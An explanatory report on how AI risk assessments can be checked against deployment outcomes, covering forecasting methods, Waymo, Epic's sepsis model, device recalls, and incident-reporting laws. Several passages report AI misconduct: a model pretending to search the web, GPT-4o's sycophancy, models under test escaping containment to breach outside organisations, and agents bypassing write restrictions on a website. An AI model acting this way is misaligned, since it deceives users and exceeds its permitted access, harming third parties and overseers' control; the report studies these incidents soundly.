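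Evidence from banking gives reason to doubt the second assumption. *Exceptions to the rule* reports that banks' exceptions were useless for predicting which banks would fail or get into distress in the financial crisis. Frequent small errors and rare disasters may have different causes, so a company that eliminates the small errors may have done little to prevent disasters.

The other substitute is to test the smaller predictions inside a risk estimate. Regulators have done this for reactors. Siu and colleagues describe studies in which component failure rates in operation generally matched the figures used in risk assessments. Predicted and observed reliability were also reasonably consistent for four of five types of safety system, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. When early analysts had to guess how often accidents would begin, they guessed too high.

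A risk assessment can get all of these right and still leave out a whole kind of accident, and checking the failure rate of pumps would not reveal the omission. The best-known American assessment of reactor safety, published in 1975, covered fire only superficially. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year prompted analysts to build detailed fire models. About 15 years later, a French study showed that the risk while a reactor is shut down, which earlier assessments had mostly ignored, can be comparable to the risk at full power.

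The health-advice company can probably best test its risk assessment by checking smaller predictions. Its risk model already contains two, one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations and one serious harm per 100 dangerous answers. If doctors reviewed a million randomly chosen conversations, they should find about ten dangerous answers. If they found 30, the company would know within weeks that its first estimate was too low.

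It is much harder to check how many dangerous answers lead to serious harm. A doctor who finds that the assistant told someone with chest pain to wait until Monday should contact that person at once, which may prevent the harm the company needs to count.

### When safeguards prevent the predicted harm

The same problem affects any risk assessment that people act on. Suppose the company predicts that a new version will cause 40 serious harms, adds a filter because of that prediction, and then observes four. The count alone can't show whether the prediction was ten times too high or the filter stopped 36 harms.

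Safeguards can make correct risk ratings look wrong. For example, assessors might correctly rate one assistant as high-risk because it would cause 20 harms per 10 million conversations without safeguards, and another as low-risk because it would cause two. If the first company adds safeguards that prevent 95% of its assistant's harms and the second adds none, the high-risk assistant will cause one harm per 10 million conversations and the low-risk assistant will cause two. Someone who looked only at these outcomes would conclude that the assessors had reversed the ratings.

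Companies can reduce this confusion by making two predictions, one with the safeguard and one without. They can usually check the first directly. To check the second, they could record every answer that the filter blocks and have doctors judge whether it would have been dangerous. Banks similarly backtest their models against both the day's actual result and a hypothetical one, which assumes that the bank kept the positions it held the evening before. The hypothetical result shows any large loss that traders may have avoided by reacting quickly during the day.

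The way a company introduces a change also affects what it can learn.

In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a randomly chosen 1% of users and expands access only if the results match its predictions. With 500,000 conversations, this stage is too small to test the limit on serious harms, which allows only 0.05 of them. But the company should expect about five dangerous answers, and 15 would be a good reason to stop. It shouldn't ask for volunteers, because people who sign up for early versions may use them differently from other users.

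A company can compare two versions of a system by randomly giving half of its users the new version and the other half the old one, so that seasons and news coverage affect both groups equally. Suppose the groups have the same number of conversations, and 12 of 16 serious harms occur with the new version. If the versions were equally safe, 12 or more of the 16 harms would occur with the new one about 4% of the time. Under-reporting distorts this comparison less than a simple count, because missing half of the harms in both groups makes the ratio less certain but doesn't bias it. Ethically, a company shouldn't withhold a safeguard that it has good reason to think people need, but it can still compare two safeguards that both seem adequate.

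Before-and-after comparisons are easier to arrange but less reliable. A company is most likely to add a filter after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Comparing the results with those from a region that gets the filter later can check for this. The company should also avoid changing anything else at the same time.

Predicting a change in risk instead of the total risk can help. The US nuclear regulator often asks how much a proposed modification would raise or lower a plant's estimated accident rate. Siu and colleagues explain that this difference is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties in an assessment, because those uncertainties similarly affect the estimates before and after the modification.

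### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

AI researchers have begun to make predictions that they can check after deployment. These are mostly about how models behave, and not yet about how many people they hurt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses small tests to predict failures that would appear only among far more queries. The researchers measure the probability that each query leads to a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries tend to rise predictably as the set grows.

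In a simplified example with invented numbers, the worst query in 100 draws a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore draw a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts (10^2.7), and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A company could thus use a test of 1,000 queries to anticipate a failure that it had never seen.

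The researchers tried this on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of set sizes, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

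However, no real users took part. A language model wrote both the test queries and the larger set that stood in for deployment. The method assumes that real queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. These assumptions also undermine the simple bound on failure rates after a clean test.

### OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI brings testing closer to real use by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. They use an automatic grader to check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

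This is very nearly the six-step method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been 15 or just under 7. Replaying conversations also makes models much less likely to recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, but it recognised almost every example from traditional tests.

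The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Without that comparison, the backtest would have made the method look much better.

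Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

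Some features of the study make its accuracy harder to judge. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't strictly pre-release. Their figures for earlier models were entirely retrospective. They also used the same grader before and after deployment. If it missed half of the lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both were too low.

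OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It could therefore just about test the health-advice company's prediction of one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, but not the company's limit of one serious harm in 10 million.

The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI had changed its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model) and made other adjustments during that time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the variation came from users. For this reason, a company should record every change it makes while it is testing a prediction.

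Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An auditor could use them as a rough check on a company's figures, though they may work less well for companies whose users differ from ChatGPT's.

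Companies also need ways to notice problems that aren't on their list. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then examine whether the assistant caused it. This is a good way to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour, but because the search picks out conversations that went badly, a company still needs a random sample to estimate how common they are.

### Forecasts of higher risk tiers

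Measure 1.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and must explain their assumptions.

Companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it in the Signatory Taskforce, which the EU's AI Office chairs, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that members at the third meeting considered combining companies' forecasts into a regularly updated view of the whole industry.

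Regular updates to forecasts are sensible, but the AI Office would have to keep the old versions, or companies could replace a bad forecast before anyone compared it with events. It would also need each company's forecast, because the average across companies can be accurate even if half are far too optimistic and half far too pessimistic.

Scoring the forecasts is straightforward in principle. If a company gives a 70% chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks by the end of 2027, a common rule gives it a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it reaches that tier in time and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% would give a penalty of 0.25 every time, so a company with a higher average than that did worse than if it had said 50% for everything.

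One forecast proves little, and the AI Office won't get many. If eight developers each made one forecast for each of the Code's four main risks, there would be only 32 forecasts, and a single breakthrough that every company copied could make most of them wrong at the same time. Developers also run the tests themselves, so a company could make its forecast come true by postponing a test.

Nobody appears to have published a score for these forecasts. Even a perfect score would show only that a company can predict its models' capabilities, not how much harm they will cause. Data on real use could help estimate that harm. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at the Taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office explained how developers could use such data in assessing systemic risks and in post-market monitoring, the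 planned collection and review of information on a system after release.

The Code already gives the Office a reason to ask for backtests, because developers' safety margins must reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. If a developer's forecasts are usually off by no more than a factor of 1.5 but were once off by a factor of 21, the developer should have to explain which of those errors its margin allows for.

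## What have deployments shown about the assessments that preceded them?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, offers the best test so far of an AI product's risk assessment, because outsiders can learn how often its cars crash and how far they drive. Before releasing new software, Waymo decides whether the cars are safe enough. It sets out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five US metropolitan areas. According to Waymo, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

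### How the crash comparison works

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file under a 2021 standing order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The order requires every operator of driverless cars to report crashes, including any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury. Leaving out an embarrassing crash would break the order, and NHTSA can investigate if reports look inconsistent. NHTSA publishes the reports, so anyone can count the crashes. The order doesn't require operators to publish their total mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, but Waymo does so voluntarily.

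The figures for human drivers come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They also raise the number of human injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. After these adjustments, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars.

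The correction for unreported crashes increases Waymo's advantage, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone doesn't use this correction. Waymo's cars had about three of these crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in recent models. This comparison removes the effect of old cars but not of drunk drivers. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain much of the difference. Crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags inflate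 whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo produced most of this evidence itself. Its method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers, largely by its own researchers, and it publishes a list that lets others match each crash to the federal data. Swiss Re's data are a useful second source, but Swiss Re did the study with Waymo. The finding that the cars crash less is still hard to dismiss, because to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers', Waymo would need to have omitted more than four-fifths of its injury crashes or greatly exaggerated its mileage.

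It is harder to say whether the record confirms Waymo's safety case. The case claims "no unreasonable risk" without setting a numerical threshold, so only a very bad crash rate could clearly contradict it. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### What the average missed

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

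Nobody could have learned of this from the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets because Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, so it isn't affected when a car drives past road workers without hitting anything. Between 1 October and 9 November the cars were in 11 incidents involving closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But 11 incidents are too few to be reassuring, since having no injuries in that many is compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident.

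Waymo already knew that its cars could drive into construction zones. They had done so in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars drove into construction zones again after California had imposed restrictions and Waymo had taken corrective action. The November halt was the second of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). So Waymo's assessment of its cars on city streets may have been sound while its assessment of this fix was wrong.

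The same thing may have happened with school buses. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

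In November Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic. It followed a collision, and Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem by the end of the month, so the cars stay off freeways.

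An average can also hide worsening safety on city streets. Waymo's figure combines all the software it has used since its driverless service began. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes over the most recent 20 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Judging whether the latest version is safe requires separate figures for it, even though they will be less precise.

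The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes. The figures don't include who was at fault, so they can't show how many of the rear-end crashes Waymo could have prevented.

### A sepsis model that looked better to its developer

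No order like NHTSA's covers the AI that warns hospitals about patients, so a bad model can stay in use for years before anyone measures how well it works. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic's own studies at three sites gave the model a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that it rates a random patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined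 outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found a similar score of 0.65.

Epic had assessed its model, but the assessment was too favourable. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it may partly have detected cases that doctors already suspected. Its developers evaluated it against labels that weren't based on clinical criteria, and it didn't transfer well to other hospitals. Hospitals could have found some of these problems by testing the model on their own patients, but many install such tools without doing so.

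Epic released a revised model in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86. This time, later testing supported the company's figures. Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. It performed better than the old model at every site.

The new model still raises many false alarms. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it was wrong about 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged. The score threshold needed to catch that share was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss far more cases than it expected. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients died.

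Hospitals benefit from Epic's better model only if they switch to it. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls allow a broader test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI devices it has authorised, including those that never caused trouble. Most reached the market through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a prospective clinical study. If the older device was never properly tested either, equivalence to it is weak evidence that the new one works.

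*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

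A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, but much of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

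One reason may be that the two groups contain different products. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. A scanner can have an electrical fault unrelated to its AI, and a clinical study of the software would not detect it.

Recalls are also a poor substitute for a count of harms. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely may recall it over a fault that a careless one would miss. Popular products also have more chances to reveal their faults. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly, but the companies may simply sell more units. Neither study could divide recalls by the number of patients treated.

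The findings suggest that missing clinical evidence is a warning sign but not a reliable predictor. Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer confirms that the device works. Clearances that lapse would be especially useful for devices that fail early, since regulators wouldn't have to wait for a recall.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

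In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

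OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, but this harm came from ordinary conversations.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable quantitative results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

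The user trial was a particularly poor check on this problem. Users are likely to give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, so sycophancy would tend to improve the trial's results. One change in the update had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether users are pleased, so the good result added little independent evidence that the update was safe.

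Hindsight makes the warning from OpenAI's expert testers look clearer than it was. Unease from testers who feel uneasy about nine updates in ten is weak evidence against any one of them. OpenAI should have paused if its testers had rarely objected before, but it has not said how often they raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is people's impressions. It also planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback. These changes are sensible, but the sycophancy tests address a failure that had already happened. Acting on an expert's unexplained doubt is more likely to help with future failures. This comes from OpenAI's own account, which is unusually frank but has not been checked by anyone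 outside the company.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate images of real people who hadn't consented from other images.

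xAI had a safety framework, but it addressed malicious use and loss of control, with catastrophic harm as its main concern. An image that humiliates one person falls far below a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and three million such images fall below it too. xAI's terms of use did forbid pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company therefore had a rule against this use, and its product broke the rule in public.

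The misuse was foreseeable. In August 2025 journalists had already shown that Grok's video generator would produce nude images of celebrities. Several regulators have asked whether anyone at X or xAI assessed the photo-editing feature before releasing it, but the answer remains unclear.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on their risks. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so for Grok. Two weeks earlier, the UK regulator Ofcom had opened its own investigation, partly to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change. These duties are relatively easy to check, because officials can find out whether a document existed on a certain date without measuring any harm. Deciding whether the assessment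 was good enough would be much harder.

Other governments acted on the product itself. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days and restored access after X gave assurances. India told X to review Grok and remove unlawful content. California's attorney general opened an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images. The blocks were the fastest way to protect people in those countries, but they produced no evidence about how the decision to release the feature was made.

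The regulators' legal powers also varied. Ofcom could investigate X but said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how the UK's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Different duties could therefore apply to the same image from the same model, depending on whether it was made on X or in the app.

X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of the requests in their first round of tests, even when the reporters told it the person hadn't consented. As with Waymo's closed lanes, a company's announcement of a fix was weak evidence that it worked.

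### When the test itself caused the harm

In the summer of 2026, models caused harm while their developers were still testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that a Claude model under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Most safety frameworks centre on the decision to release a model and use test results to inform it. This assumes that the test is safe to run. If a model can do serious damage during the test, the developer needs to judge beforehand how dangerous the model might be and how well the test environment will contain it. Neither company's disclosure makes clear whether this judgement was wrong or was never made.

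Constantin reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The Commission's first such requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

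By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and the formal investigations it was preparing could be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers such research, because of its research exemption.

The Commission could reply by citing either of two articles in the Act. Under Article 2, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real companies. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither developer intended its model to attack anyone. Article 55 is probably the stronger argument. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development,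 as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would be odd if everything before release were exempt.

The companies could still argue that Article 55 binds only providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider only when it puts the model on the market. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the companies later sold the models involved, or closely related ones.

### Sorting the failures

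An assessment can fail because its criterion is wrong, because a test gives the wrong answer, because the company doesn't follow its strategy, or because nobody assessed the use that caused the harm. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case.

| Case | Most likely failure | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo on city streets | None evident in the crash record | Fairly, though Waymo supplies the mileage |
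| Waymo on freeways | Poor test of whether earlier corrections had worked | Fairly |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Poor test | Very; several outside studies agree |
| Recalled medical devices | Partly the wrong criterion, since similarity to an older device doesn't show that a new one works | Weak; other causes may explain much of the link |
| GPT-4o update | Poor test; OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but didn't test for it | Fairly, on OpenAI's own account |
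| Grok's image editing | Strategy not followed, a use nobody assessed, or both | Unclear until the investigations end |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models under test | Containment failed; perhaps nobody had assessed the risk properly | Unclear |

Poor tests appear most often, but that may be because outsiders can detect them most easily. Researchers at Michigan could test Epic's model without seeing any internal documents. Showing that a company ignored its own strategy usually requires its records or a confession. Grok is an exception because its terms of use and the images were both public.

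These cases are also well known mostly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often assessments fail. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI products in a year and five cause a scandal. The other 995 assessments might all have been sound, or hundreds might have missed harms that nobody noticed. Famous failures also tend to be easy to see. Anyone could take a screenshot of a flattering answer or an altered photograph, but an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects may never find out. And a company that publishes a candid account of its mistake is more likely to appear in a list like this than one that says nothing.

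Famous cases are just as unreliable as a guide to causes. OpenAI's lack of a specific test for sycophancy before its update looks like the reason for the failure, but it would not have been a useful warning if most developers whose updates went well had no such test either. To find out, researchers need to compare failures with successes. Of the evidence here, only the recall studies do this, since they began with a list of authorised devices, about 94% of which had never been recalled. In those studies, the apparent cause turned out to be much less certain.

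## Can outcomes be compared across jurisdictions?

Governments regulate the same AI products in different ways, so researchers could in principle learn which rules work by comparing how many people are harmed under each. They would need each jurisdiction to count harm in the same way. Laws that require companies to report incidents are the most likely source of comparable counts, but these laws are new and define incidents differently.

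### Who has to report what

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What is published | Status in December 2026 |
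|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties, involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority where the incident occurred, which tells the Commission | No duty to publish | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules don't yet |
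| EU Code of Practice | The same harms plus serious cybersecurity breaches, involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish | In use; the underlying duty is enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to subvert controls | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | In force |
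| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the department | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No duty to report single incidents; developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to them | None | Science ministry, which receives an account of these measures | No duty to publish | In force |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | No duty to report; the government may investigate infringements of people's rights | None | Nobody | The government's findings, if it chooses | In force |
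| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content that a provider finds on its service | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities | No duty to publish | In force |

China also requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A Chinese incident total based on the generative AI rules would mostly count cases of forbidden content, so it could not be meaningfully compared with California's count of catastrophes and near-catastrophes.

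Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the postponed provisions. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it was still consulting on a draft that autumn.

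Few reports have become public under any of these laws. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027, and no regulator appears to have released totals. Outsiders have learned about reports in the EU mostly from the Commission's spokespeople and the press.

### Three incidents and one known report

OpenAI's AI agents were involved in at least three incidents in 2026 that the company might have had to report. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did report to the AI Office. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents had also visited a website where German software developers share and edit pages. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. They got around the restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips about the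 program they were running under.

The third incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv also says that OpenAI didn't report the incident on the German website, and suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

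Two people who agree about what happened could therefore count either one or three OpenAI incidents. The EU AI Act doesn't settle the count because it doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Even the Hugging Face incident might not count in California. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough. California's definition, as the National Law Review summarises it, mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in. The incident could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, but that test concerns how the models treated their developer rather than the breach at Hugging Face, which is what matters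 under the Code.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose people in two countries each hold 50 million conversations with the invented health-advice assistant. Country A receives 12 reports of serious harm and country B receives six. A's hospitals look for such cases, and 80% of them are reported, compared with 30% in B. The true totals are therefore 12/0.8 = 15 harms in A and 6/0.3 = 20 in B, so B has more harm despite having half as many reports.

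The reversal depends on an estimate of B's capture rate. If B captured 40% of its harms, the two countries' corrected totals would be equal. Even if the estimate is right, the corrected totals don't show that the assistant is more dangerous in B. If it were equally safe in both countries, chance alone would split 35 harms at least as unevenly as 20 to 15 about half the time.

Report counts aren't comparable either. Under the Code, a developer may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen before the report on the first is due. A faulty update that injures 40 people in a week could therefore lead to one report in the EU and 40 in a country that requires a report for each victim.

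Some harms will be missing from a law's statistics because companies report them under another law. If the health-advice assistant were a high-risk medical device, Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. It would report deaths to medical device regulators. A researcher who relied on Article 73 reports would therefore miss any deaths the assistant had caused.

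The biggest omission from both sets of reporting requirements is how many people used the model or how often, without which nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Counsel Stack reproduces the four things a Californian report must contain: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The Code requires much more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any relevant data on near misses.

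Exposure to AI differs widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If two countries have the same population but 50% of people use an assistant in one and 10% in the other, an equally safe assistant will cause five times as many harms in the first. A developer could correct for most of this difference by giving regulators a yearly count of conversations by country. It already has this data, though the counts will be somewhat inaccurate because some users hide their location.

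### What the public databases contain

Since governments publish so little, researchers often turn to public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type and severity.

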